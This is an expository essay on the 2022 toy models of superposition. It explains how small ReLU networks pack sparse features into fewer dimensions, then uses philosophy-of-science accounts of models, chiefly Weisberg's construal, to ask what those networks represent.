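# What the toy model of superposition represents, by accounts of scientific representation

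## The toy superposition networks, and what it means for a model to have a target

In research on artificial neural networks, superposition means that a network encodes more features of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration. The group, based at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard University, trained very small networks of a few simple kinds on artificial data. Under certain conditions, these networks packed several features into each dimension and recovered them fairly well.

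The networks have no practical use. They copy a list of numbers or compute the numbers' absolute values. Researchers study them for what they might reveal about large networks, especially language models, which predict and write text. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and superposition would explain why. Researchers therefore call the small networks "toy models" and reason from them to much bigger ones. A model is ordinarily a model *of* something, but it is not obvious what these are models of. They might represent a particular language model, neural networks in general, a network that nobody has built, or nothing outside themselves. The answer depends partly on one's account of scientific models and partly on how the networks work.

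### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of simple steps. In each step, a *neuron* multiplies the incoming numbers by its *weights*, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and usually passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input. The relevant nonlinear function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Training means adjusting the weights and biases in many small steps to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one.

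The activations of a layer with m neurons form a list of m numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space. When feature i is present with strength xᵢ, it contributes an arrow of that strength along its direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present, their arrows add up. It is harder to say exactly what counts as a feature in a large network, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing firmly to any of them.

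A neuron is one axis of this space. If every feature lay along an axis, a researcher could interpret the network one neuron at a time. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than the space has dimensions. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up some of the activity of other features, which is called *interference*.

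Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane and are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

### The ReLU output network

The network behind most of the 2022 results takes a list x of n numbers and is trained to return the same list. Each number is one feature, so there is no question about what counts as a feature. In the synthetic data, each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent in the basic set-up. Each also has an *importance* Iᵢ, which sets how heavily an error on that feature counts.

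The difficulty is that the list has to pass through a space of only m dimensions, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Its transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along the direction that encoded it. Training lowers the squared error weighted by importance, summed over features and inputs:

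L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Writing out a single output makes the problem visible:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, and it is zero only if Wᵢ is at right angles to the direction of every other active feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained a comparison network that is identical except that it lacks the ReLU. It encodes the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would. It never goes into superposition, because in a linear network both positive and negative interference do harm, and the harm always outweighs the gain from an extra feature.

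The ReLU changes the balance. Consider an input on which only feature i is active, at full strength. Up to a constant factor, the loss over all such inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network encodes more features. The second measures interference, which now passes through a ReLU. If two directions point away from each other, Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the ReLU cuts the readout of feature j to zero, which is correct because feature j is absent. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time. A small positive interference can also add almost nothing, since a slightly negative bias pushes it below zero. This no longer holds when several features are active together. Sparsity matters so much because the sparser the data, the larger the share of non-zero inputs that have a single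 active feature.

Several papers from 2026 still start from the equation used in the original experiments. One is *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, whose key question is when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is a good copy of any sparse x.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension (n = 2, m = 1), so W is a pair of numbers. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. We compare two ways of setting the weights.

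The first stores the features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, they partly cancel. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3 the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. This holds for any pair. The smaller of two independent uniform draws has a mean square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is

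p²(I₁ + I₂)/6

The second way gives the whole dimension to feature 1 and gives up on feature 2: W = [1, 0], with a bias that makes the network return the average value of feature 2, p/2, every time. Feature 1 comes out perfectly. Feature 2 costs its variance, which is the mean of its square, p/3, minus the square of its mean, p²/4:

I₂(p/3 − p²/4)

With both importances equal to 1, superposition has a lower loss than dropping feature 2 whenever p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.0033 and 0.0308 respectively. If feature 2 matters only a tenth as much as feature 1 (I₁ = 1, I₂ = 0.1), superposition has the lower loss only below p = 0.16. Collisions must be rarer because superposition now puts an important feature at risk for the sake of a minor one. In general, as long as feature 2 is no more important than feature 1, the crossover is at p = 4I₂/(2I₁ + 5I₂), which is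 never zero. The loss from superposition shrinks with p² and the loss from dropping a feature roughly with p, so superposition always has the lower loss when features are sufficiently rare.

Training can find better weights than either of these two fixed candidates. Tom McGrath of DeepMind made this point in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper. He solved the loss exactly for two features and one dimension, leaving out the biases. The best weights often resembled the candidates but differed from them in size, and over part of the range they shifted smoothly as sparsity changed. He also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed, with W₁ and W₂ both close to 1/√2. The two features then share one direction, and the network returns their average for each. With equal importances, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping a feature and guessing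 its mean, and this solution needs no bias. The figures 4/7 and 0.16 therefore do not predict where a trained network will switch solutions, because they only mark where one hand-picked solution starts to have a lower loss than another.

They also depend on the data. In a version Shi and colleagues work through, each feature is either on or off, the network returns zero for a dropped feature, and the crossover comes at p = 1/2. Their version also shows what the ReLU contributes. The best linear readout of h = x₁ − x₂ accounts for half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout of the same h approaches all of it as the features become rarer.

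Elhage and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with trained networks. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often features were active from always to one time in a hundred. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The results form a map with three regions, in which the second feature is absent, takes up the whole dimension, or shares it with the first in superposition. The borders are mostly sharp, and the paper uses the term "phase change" to mean only that the change is discontinuous. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the maps and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

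### Larger networks and their geometry

The same pattern appears with more features. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the ReLU output network behaved like the linear one and encoded only the five most important features. As sparsity rose, the less important features went into superposition first, in *antipodal pairs*, which point in exactly opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions until sparsity was high, when they too went into superposition. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

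With only two dimensions, one can draw the result as arrows. Given five features of unequal importance and dense data, two features get perpendicular arrows and the other three get none. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs. At 90%, all five form a pentagon.

To study such shapes more systematically, the group made all features equally important and equally sparse, and trained networks with n = 400 and m = 30. They then asked how much of a dimension each feature gets, and defined the *dimensionality* of feature i as

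Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network encodes the feature. The denominator projects every feature, including feature i itself, onto the direction of feature i and so measures how many features share it. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and one in an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

Five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, form a pentagon. The projections onto any one arrow are 1 for the arrow itself, cos 72° ≈ 0.309 for each of its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.809 for each of the two on the far side. The squares add up to 1 + 2(0.0955) + 2(0.6545) = 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5 for each of the five features, which share two dimensions equally. A pentagon needs sparser data than antipodal pairs do because the neighbours interfere positively, and the ReLU removes only the negative interference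 from the far side. The trained networks counter the positive interference with a small negative bias, and compensate for the bias with slightly longer weights. Lengthening all five arrows by the same factor leaves D unchanged.

In the trained networks, Dᵢ clustered at a few fractions, though nothing forces it to take simple values. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, Elhage and colleagues found 3/4 (four features in three dimensions, forming a tetrahedron), 2/3 (three features in two dimensions, forming a triangle), 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions, forming a square antiprism) and 0 (features that the network does not encode). Larger arrangements tended to split into these shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so that features in different shapes did not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it, which gives three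 features with D = 2/3 and two with D = 1/2.

Mathematicians call these evenly spread arrangements *tight frames*. In a tight frame, the sum of squared projections is the same along every direction in the subspace. The dimensionalities within a piece therefore add up to the number of dimensions it occupies. For example, five features, each with a dimensionality of 2/5, occupy two dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proved that features fall into tight frames when such a network uses its full capacity, and its classification covers all the shapes reported in 2022.

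The shapes depend on the features being alike. In a pentagon network with each feature active 5% of the time, making one feature rarer at first only distorted the pentagon. Once that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four in two antipodal pairs. Correlations between features also affected the arrangement. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

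Elhage and colleagues report two further results that bear on comparisons with large networks. First, features jumped from one dimensionality to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. Second, the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition set in. Superposition had this effect because other features leak into each output, so small changes spread over many inputs can add up to a large error.

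Network size also makes a difference. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained ReLU output networks on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and the others had almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the share of features encoded rose continuously to 100%, and the width needed to encode them all grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features. At every width, the networks encoded more features than they had dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore predicted these results by treating the directions as overlapping about as much as random ones would, without using polygons. So even for a single equation, the tidy geometry is a finding about certain sizes and sparsities, while superposition itself occurs much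 more widely.

### Networks with neurons, and a network that computes

The middle layer of the ReLU output network has no neurons in any interesting sense. Rotating all the directions in W together leaves WᵀW, and therefore the network's behaviour, unchanged. Since nothing singles out one set of axes, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron in this layer is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues needed other networks to study that question.

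The next model also applies a ReLU to the middle layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). With 10 features and 5 neurons, dense data produced neurons that each responded to one feature. Sparser data produced a mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and very sparse data produced only polysemantic ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes a serious weakness in this setup, which is that the extra ReLU doesn't help the model copy its input, and training bypasses it where possible, for instance by pushing the neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect.

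The last network's task does require the ReLU. Active features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to return their absolute values. Since abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons per feature suffice, one for each sign. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. The main experiment had n = 100 features and only m = 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features two neurons each. On dense data, each neuron served a single feature. When features were active 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations, so it was computing with features in superposition as well as storing them.

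"Toy Models of Superposition" works out part of the mechanism in one such network. A neuron receives one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and passes on its activation with the reciprocal weights, 1/2 and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, but the first also leaks into the second output at four times its strength, and the second leaks into the first output at a quarter of its strength. Another neuron suppresses the second output whenever the strong leak would occur, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

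"The toy model of superposition" thus covers several different objects:

| Network | Equations | Task | Sizes in the 2022 experiments described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x′ = WᵀWx + b | copy x | n = 20, m = 5 |
| ReLU output | x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) | copy x | from n = 2, m = 1 to n = 400, m = 30 |
| ReLU hidden layer | h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) | copy x | n = 10, m = 5 |
| Absolute value | h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b) | compute abs(x) | n = 3, m = 6 and n = 100, m = 40 |

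The famous geometry comes from the second row, and the results about polysemantic neurons come from the last two. Someone who cites "the toy model" to support a claim about language models may be relying on either set of results, and the networks need not all model the same thing.

### Models, targets and accuracy

All of these results are facts about the small networks. In one trained network, for example, five features form a pentagon at 90% sparsity, whether or not anything else resembles that network. Scientists usually want to use a model to learn about something other than the model.

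Many scientific models stand for a selected part or aspect of the world, which philosophers call the *target system*, or target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the Bohr model of the atom and the scale model of a bridge among its standard examples. Another is a ship built at a hundredth of full size. Engineers tow it through a tank and measure the resistance it meets in order to learn what resistance the real ship will meet. Multiplying the measurement by a hundred would give the wrong answer, because the relation between the two resistances is nonlinear and complicated, and engineers had to work it out separately. Learning from a model therefore requires studying it carefully, knowing what it stands for, and knowing how to get from a finding about the model to a claim about the target.

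Philosophers call this *surrogative reasoning*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of scientific representation to allow for it. An example from the debate shows why. Someone at dinner can announce that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar, and perhaps it then does, but nobody can learn anything about Madagascar by examining the salt shaker.

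A model can represent a target and still be wrong about it. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a ball of positive charge, was about atoms but described them incorrectly. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it misrepresents its target, which is different from failing to represent one. Models of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, have no target because the ether doesn't exist. Philosophers disagree over whether such models represent anything.

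A model can also be accurate in some respects and not in others. A wooden car in a wind tunnel has the right shape but the wrong material, which is not a defect for studying airflow. A model doesn't have to look like its target either. So the toy networks' small size and artificial data do not by themselves stop them from representing language models, or even from representing them accurately in some respect. We need to know which respects the modellers had in mind.

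Machine learning and philosophy use the words "represent" and "model" differently. Machine-learning researchers say that a network "represents" a feature when its activations carry the feature along some direction. This is a relation between a network's internal activations and its input, and "encode" is a clearer word for it. In the philosopher's sense, representation is a relation between a whole model and a target outside it. The two relations are independent. For example, the two-dimensional toy network encodes five features even if nobody ever uses it to learn about anything else. In machine learning, any trained network is a model, as in "language model", but in the philosophy of science, on the usual view, an object becomes a model through the use that people make of it. A toy network is a model in the first sense, but it is an open question whether it is also one in the second sense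 and, if so, what it is a model of.

Whether the toy network has a target, and what that target is, affects what would count as a mistake. Suppose researchers established that language models never arrange features in pentagons. If language models are the target, and the modellers meant the geometry to apply to them, then the toy network misrepresents them in that respect. (Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is partly peculiar to their networks.) If the target is some class of networks that excludes language models, the discovery does not show that the toy network misrepresents its target. If there is no target, the toy network misrepresents nothing, and the pentagon is only a fact about how ReLU(WᵀWx + b) behaves after training on sparse data.

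## What the authors say their networks stand for

Elhage and colleagues come closest to naming a target near the end of their paper, where they ask why anyone should be interested in toy models and answer that the toy networks are "useful proxies" for studying the superposition they suspect exists in real neural networks. Taken alone, this description would make real networks the target, but some of their other descriptions of the toy networks suggest a different target, or none.

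### Candidate targets

The phrase "real neural networks" covers several kinds of network. When Elhage and colleagues compare their results with practice, they mention InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They also match particular toy networks to parts of a real one. The middle layer of the ReLU output network, the best-known toy network, has no true neurons, and they offer it as an analogue of word embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words) and of the residual stream (the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to). They are more interested in layers that do have neurons, and they built the networks with a ReLU in the middle for those. They don't match any toy network to a specific trained language model.

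Chris Olah, who suggested the original toy network, still reasons from small networks to large ones. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use toy networks to study an obstacle researchers face in moving from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining the network more broadly.

The 2022 paper's list of key results ends with a much weaker claim. The toy networks are themselves ReLU networks, so Elhage and colleagues think it fair to say that neural networks have these properties "in at least some regimes", though they find it "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks. On this description, the toy network is an example of a neural network rather than a stand-in for other networks. One example is enough to show that neural networks *can* go into superposition, whether or not it resembles any other network. This matters because researchers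 could dismiss the superposition hypothesis if networks couldn't encode more features than they have neurons. But researchers can't tell from the example alone whether any language model is in superposition.

When Elhage and colleagues revised the web version of the paper, they added two sentences to the introduction that differ in scope. In one, they claim that superposition in the toy network is the "ground truth" about that network, not just a helpful way of interpreting it afterwards. This claim is only about the toy network, and it is safe because the researchers made the features themselves. In the other, they claim that their theory explains why neurons sometimes respond to one feature and sometimes to many. They don't restrict this claim to toy networks, and it can be true of neurons in general only if the toy networks stand for other networks.

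Elhage and colleagues describe the input x as the activations of an "idealized, disentangled larger model", a hypothetical neural network that nobody has trained and that has one neuron for each feature. The experiment tests how well a smaller space can store those activations and give them back. The hypothesis behind it is that real networks are in some sense noisy simulations of larger, much sparser ones. This is most explicit in the set-up of the absolute value network, where the input and output layers stand for layers of the hypothetical network and the middle layer stands for the smaller network that a researcher would actually observe.

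The paper's title suggests another candidate, superposition itself. According to the abstract, however, the toy model is one in which polysemanticity can be fully understood, and polysemanticity can occur without superposition. The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, argues that scientists never compare a model with a phenomenon in all its detail, but with a target system that leaves out most of the phenomenon's properties. Superposition always occurs in some network, so naming it as the target still leaves open which networks the model represents.

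Finally, Elhage and colleagues write that they came to find the toy networks "surprisingly interesting in their own right". Studying a network for its own sake requires no target. In one part of the paper, the toy network becomes the target of a two-feature calculation, which they call a "toy model of the toy model" and check against trained networks by comparing two maps. The paper makes the model, the target and the test explicit here, which it seldom does when the toy network is the model.

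One remark in "Toy Models of Superposition" also relates the networks to brains. Some neuroscientists suspect that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them only when sending them to other areas. Because the absolute value network can compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggest that all neural codes might be compressed to some degree.

### Three definitions of "feature"

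The imagined larger network is closely tied to the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues want "feature" to cover all the interpretable properties that researchers have found neurons or directions responding to, from curves in images to famous people. They consider three definitions.

The broadest definition of a feature, any function of the input, doesn't fit the way researchers use the word. "Cat plus car" is a function of the input, but it seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car", rather than a feature itself.

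Elhage and colleagues want to be able to call a property a feature even if no human understands it, which a narrower definition would rule out. For example, AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some important chemical structure that nobody understands yet.

"Toy Models of Superposition" provisionally defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in vision networks above a certain size. For properties that so far appear only in polysemantic neurons, the hope is that a larger network would give each one its own neuron. The paper acknowledges that the definition is slightly circular and says it would be a mistake to settle on any definition too early.

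In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues compare this definition to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus. For each feature, there has to be some size at which networks give it a neuron, but there need not be a size at which every feature has one. They expect that arbitrarily large networks can still keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, and they often imagine an infinite number of features whose importance approaches zero. If that is right, no trained network of any size is the "disentangled" network whose activations x stands for, because that network has exactly n features, a neuron for each and no interference.

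In the same footnote, Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is of little use for features that researchers only hypothesize about or observe in superposition, which is by far the more common case and the one the toy network is about. They avoid this difficulty in the toy network by stipulating that each coordinate of x is a feature. They say this is why they can study superposition in toy networks, when nobody knows what the features are in large ones.

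### Weisberg's construal

Weisberg's account of models offers a way to sort these statements. He holds that a structure, whether concrete, mathematical or computational, becomes a model only together with an interpretation. Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, calls this interpretation the *construal*, a term he credits to Peter Godfrey-Smith. His later example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a chessboard and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. In a computer version, the agents usually end up with about 70% like neighbours. The construal has four parts:

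- The *assignment* specifies the target and which part of the model stands for which part of it. In Schelling's model, squares stand for addresses and coins for households from two racial groups.
- The *intended scope* settles which aspects of the target the model covers, and so which properties of the model to take seriously. Schelling's board is a perfectly regular grid, but nobody means that cities are.
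- *Dynamical fidelity criteria* set how close the model's output must come to the target's. For a model of predators and prey, one might require population sizes within 10 of the true figures.
- *Representational fidelity criteria* set how closely the model's inner workings must match the causes at work in the target. Someone who only wants to know how a city could possibly become segregated need not demand realistic rules of movement.

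The construal depends on the modeller's intentions, so two people can use the same structure with different construals. Weisberg also observes that modellers often leave the assignment unstated because their field has conventions for reading such models. Leaving it unstated is therefore not a fault in itself, provided that readers would all make the same assignment.

Grindrod (2024) has already applied the construal to neural networks. In *Modelling Language*, he treats language models as scientific models of a public language, and considers the objection that nobody could fill in the construal's entries, because training sets a language model's billions of weights and researchers don't know which parts stand for what. Grindrod answers that techniques for interpreting networks, along with tests of their linguistic abilities, can help researchers fill in the entries.

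Researchers chose every part of the toy networks and can inspect all the weights, but the networks' connection to a target is uncertain. Grindrod calls this *link uncertainty*, the philosopher Sullivan's term for the extent to which a model lacks empirical support and an adequate link to its target.

### The assignment for the ReLU output network

Elhage and colleagues don't use Weisberg's terms, but their reasons for each design choice supply most of an assignment:

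| Part of the toy network | What it stands for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Input coordinate xᵢ | One neuron of the imagined larger network, such as a curve detector | Which properties of real images or texts these are |
| Middle layer h | Word embeddings or the residual stream | Which network and which layer |
| Column Wᵢ | The direction of feature i in that layer | Nothing, if features have directions |
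| Final ReLU | The activation function that comes into play when a network computes with its features | Whether other activation functions would do |
| Sparsity S | How rarely a feature occurs | Its value in any real network |
| Importance Iᵢ | How much a feature helps with the network's task | Its value in any real network |

The first row is ambiguous because Elhage and colleagues also describe x as synthetic data that simulate the "true underlying features" of a task, which makes each coordinate a property of the data rather than a neuron. The two descriptions agree on their preferred definition of a feature, as anything that would have its own neuron in a large enough network, but can differ on the other two definitions.

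W also has no counterpart among the weights of a language model. Real features are "almost certainly" nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear. A language model has to compute from the text whether it is in French, whereas the toy network receives the answer as a number. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer tried to narrow this gap with a modified toy network whose input is a shorter, non-sparse list computed from the sparse features. They describe it in a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to the web version of the paper.

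The tasks also differ, since a language model is trained to predict text and the toy network is trained to return the list of numbers it is given. Elhage and colleagues connect the two tasks through the importance of each feature, treating the benefit of encoding a feature in the toy network as analogous to how much that feature could improve a real network's predictions.

### Scope and fidelity

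The scope has to be pieced together from the assumptions behind the data. Elhage and colleagues build in three assumptions about real features:

- Features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.
- There are more features than neurons. Large language models know about people of very modest prominence, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons.
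- Features differ in importance. A detector for floppy ears is valuable to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, while other features barely improve its performance.

"Toy Models of Superposition" treats other choices as matters of convenience. The authors call it "arbitrary" to draw the active values from a uniform distribution, and think that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. They limit the number of features for computational reasons. They read the features back with the transpose of W partly to make clear which direction belongs to which feature. Numbers that depend on the arbitrary distribution presumably should not count as predictions about language models. For example, in the two-feature case with equal importances, the crossover is at p = 4/7 with uniform values. If features were simply on or off, the loss would be 2p² from superposition and p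 − p² from replacing a feature by its average, which puts the crossover at p = 1/3.

It is harder to settle what, if anything, the geometry stands for. In their most systematic study of it, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important, which drops the third assumption. They chose this uniform case because it is easier to reason about, and they say that superposition in the real world is almost certainly not uniform. They hope the non-uniform case can be understood as a distortion of the uniform one, as when a pentagon stretches before it breaks up into pairs. This is a reason to study pentagons, but it doesn't settle whether a pentagon in the toy network stands for anything.

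Elhage and colleagues leave their fidelity criteria mostly unstated. In place of dynamical criteria, they ask whether the toy networks' predictions are consistent with what researchers have seen of polysemantic neurons, and they list four observations that fit. All four are qualitative, and they specify no tolerance for any of them. Two concern which kinds of neuron exist, and these match the network that has a ReLU in its hidden layer. They can't test the ReLU output network, which has no such neurons. The loss couldn't easily measure how much superposition helps either, because networks go into superposition when the data become sparser, which changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable.

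For representational fidelity, Elhage and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the benefit of encoding another feature competes with the interference it causes, but they don't say how closely a language model has to follow it. A strict standard would require that training a language model strike the same balance for the same reasons, while a loose one would require only that language models encode more features than they have dimensions, however that comes about. They list as open questions how realistic the toy networks are, whether they capture the important properties of real networks with respect to superposition, and how anyone could tell. Answering the last question would require fidelity criteria.

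Another open question is how to estimate the importance and sparsity of features in real networks. Elhage and colleagues write that these are the most important properties to know for anyone who takes the toy networks seriously. They suggest training networks of different sizes, or with different amounts of regularization, and trying to infer the values from the results. Without these estimates, a researcher can't say whether a language model corresponds to a toy network with pentagons, one with antipodal pairs or one with no superposition.

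### Which results they expect to generalize

Near the start of the paper, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalize to real networks. In the discussion section, they think superposition and the difference between single-feature and polysemantic neurons are likely to generalize, and perhaps the link between superposition and adversarial attacks as well. They are much less certain about other results, especially the geometry and the learning dynamics. They present this ranking as their intuition.

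Their comments on individual results mostly agree with it. The geometry struck them as almost "too elegant to be true", and they pursued it because even a partial match in real networks would help a great deal in understanding those networks. In a brief later comment, included in the paper's web version, two of them, Tom Henighan and Olah, reported that cleaner shapes often seemed to emerge when more features had to share the space and when training ran longer. The tidiness therefore depends partly on settings that the experimenter chooses, which gives some reason for caution.

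Elhage and colleagues are also careful about adversarial attacks, which have good explanations that don't involve superposition. They are unsure whether the absolute value network's task is typical of computation in superposition or a special case. But many of the network's neurons have one large weight and several small ones, so their strongest activations come from a single feature and their weaker ones from a mixture. Researchers have seen the same pattern in language models, and Elhage and colleagues take this as a hint, though "only suggestive", that the toy networks illuminate general phenomena.

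The phase changes appear in neither group of the ranking, although Elhage and colleagues rely on them when discussing how to get rid of superposition. They treat the sharp transitions in toy networks as grounds for hope. If superposition is a phase, every network may have a regime without it, and researchers could eliminate superposition completely instead of only reducing it. This conclusion about all networks rests on transitions in very small ones, and McGrath's exact solution of the smallest case shows that the best weights change smoothly over part of the range.

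## Models of a particular network or of networks in general

In *Simulation and Similarity* (2013), his book on scientific modelling, Weisberg distinguishes four kinds of modelling by what the modeller wants to learn about:

- *Target-directed modelling* has one specific target. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a working tidal model of San Francisco Bay to find out what damming the bay would do.
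- *Generalized modelling* concerns a whole class of things. Biologists who ask why sexual reproduction evolved at all use models that contain no details about any particular species.
- *Hypothetical modelling* has a target that doesn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine.
- *Targetless modelling* has no target. The usual example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between "alive" and "dead" depending on their neighbours.

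These are ways of using a model, and one structure can be used in several of them. Weisberg uses Schelling's chessboard both to ask how a city could become segregated and to explain segregation in Philadelphia. The philosopher Elliott-Graves (2022), in *What are general models about?*, thinks the second use is a mistake, and her reasons are also relevant to the toy networks.

Only the first two kinds of modelling, target-directed and generalized, have targets that exist. On a target-directed reading, the toy networks model a particular network, such as one language model. On a generalized reading, they model neural networks in general, or some broad class of them.

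### Carving out a target

A target is only part of a phenomenon, so modellers have to decide which part. According to Elliott-Graves, as Weisberg reports, they first partition the phenomenon into parts and properties in whatever way is useful for their question. Then they leave out those they can omit without distortion.

The case of the Vancouver Island marmot shows how much work this can take. The marmot's numbers fell to about 70 in 1998, although food was plentiful and nobody hunted it. Ecologists investigating the decline first mapped where the marmots lived. They took the individual animal as their unit, rather than the gene or the whole ecosystem, and recorded ages, sexes, births and deaths. They ignored eye colour from the start, but left out predators only after checking that predation had barely increased. The resulting population figures didn't fit the standard equation for population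 growth. The missing factor was social, as marmots had trouble finding mates at low densities.

Koch, in a review of *Simulation and Similarity*, objects that a target produced in this way is itself a model. He argues that distinguishing the model from the target is misleading if the researcher chooses the target's elements and boundaries. He is right that the boundaries are partly conventional, as the city limits of Philadelphia are, but choosing what to measure doesn't determine the results. The ecologists chose to count marmots by age and sex, and the counts then didn't fit the equation they had started with.

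### One layer of one language model

For a language model, the first choices are easy. A researcher could pick one trained model, one point in its residual stream and one body of text. The text must be specified because it affects how often each feature occurs. A feature for French, for example, is rarer in English newspapers than on the web as a whole. The width of the layer, m, is known exactly.

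Ecologists can see where one marmot ends and the next begins, but the toy network requires a partition into features, which is much harder. Features in a trained network aren't labelled, and if the layer is in superposition, it has more features than axes to inspect.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried to count features in this situation, and described the attempt in a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to their paper. They first made artificial data by combining features they had chosen. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active units at a time, recovered those features almost exactly. Three ways of estimating the number of features also looked promising on the artificial data. When they applied the method to activations from a small language model, the first results were inconclusive, possibly because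 the autoencoders were too small or undertrained.

Even with a partition, the researcher would have to set the toy network's parameters from measurements: the number of features n, the sparsity and importance of each feature, and how often features occur together, since correlated features are arranged differently. A million features would have a million sparsities, a million importances and about 500 billion pairwise correlations. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues didn't know how to estimate even the sparsities and importances for a real network.

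Some of these numbers matter less than others. Elhage and colleagues found that when all features are alike, n makes no difference as long as it is much larger than m, and doubling m doubles the number of features the toy network encodes. They also plotted the number of dimensions per encoded feature (m divided by the sum of the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖²) against sparsity. The curve has a plateau at 1/2, where features sit in antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsities. So if a layer's features were all alike, a rough estimate of their sparsity might be enough to predict two features per dimension.

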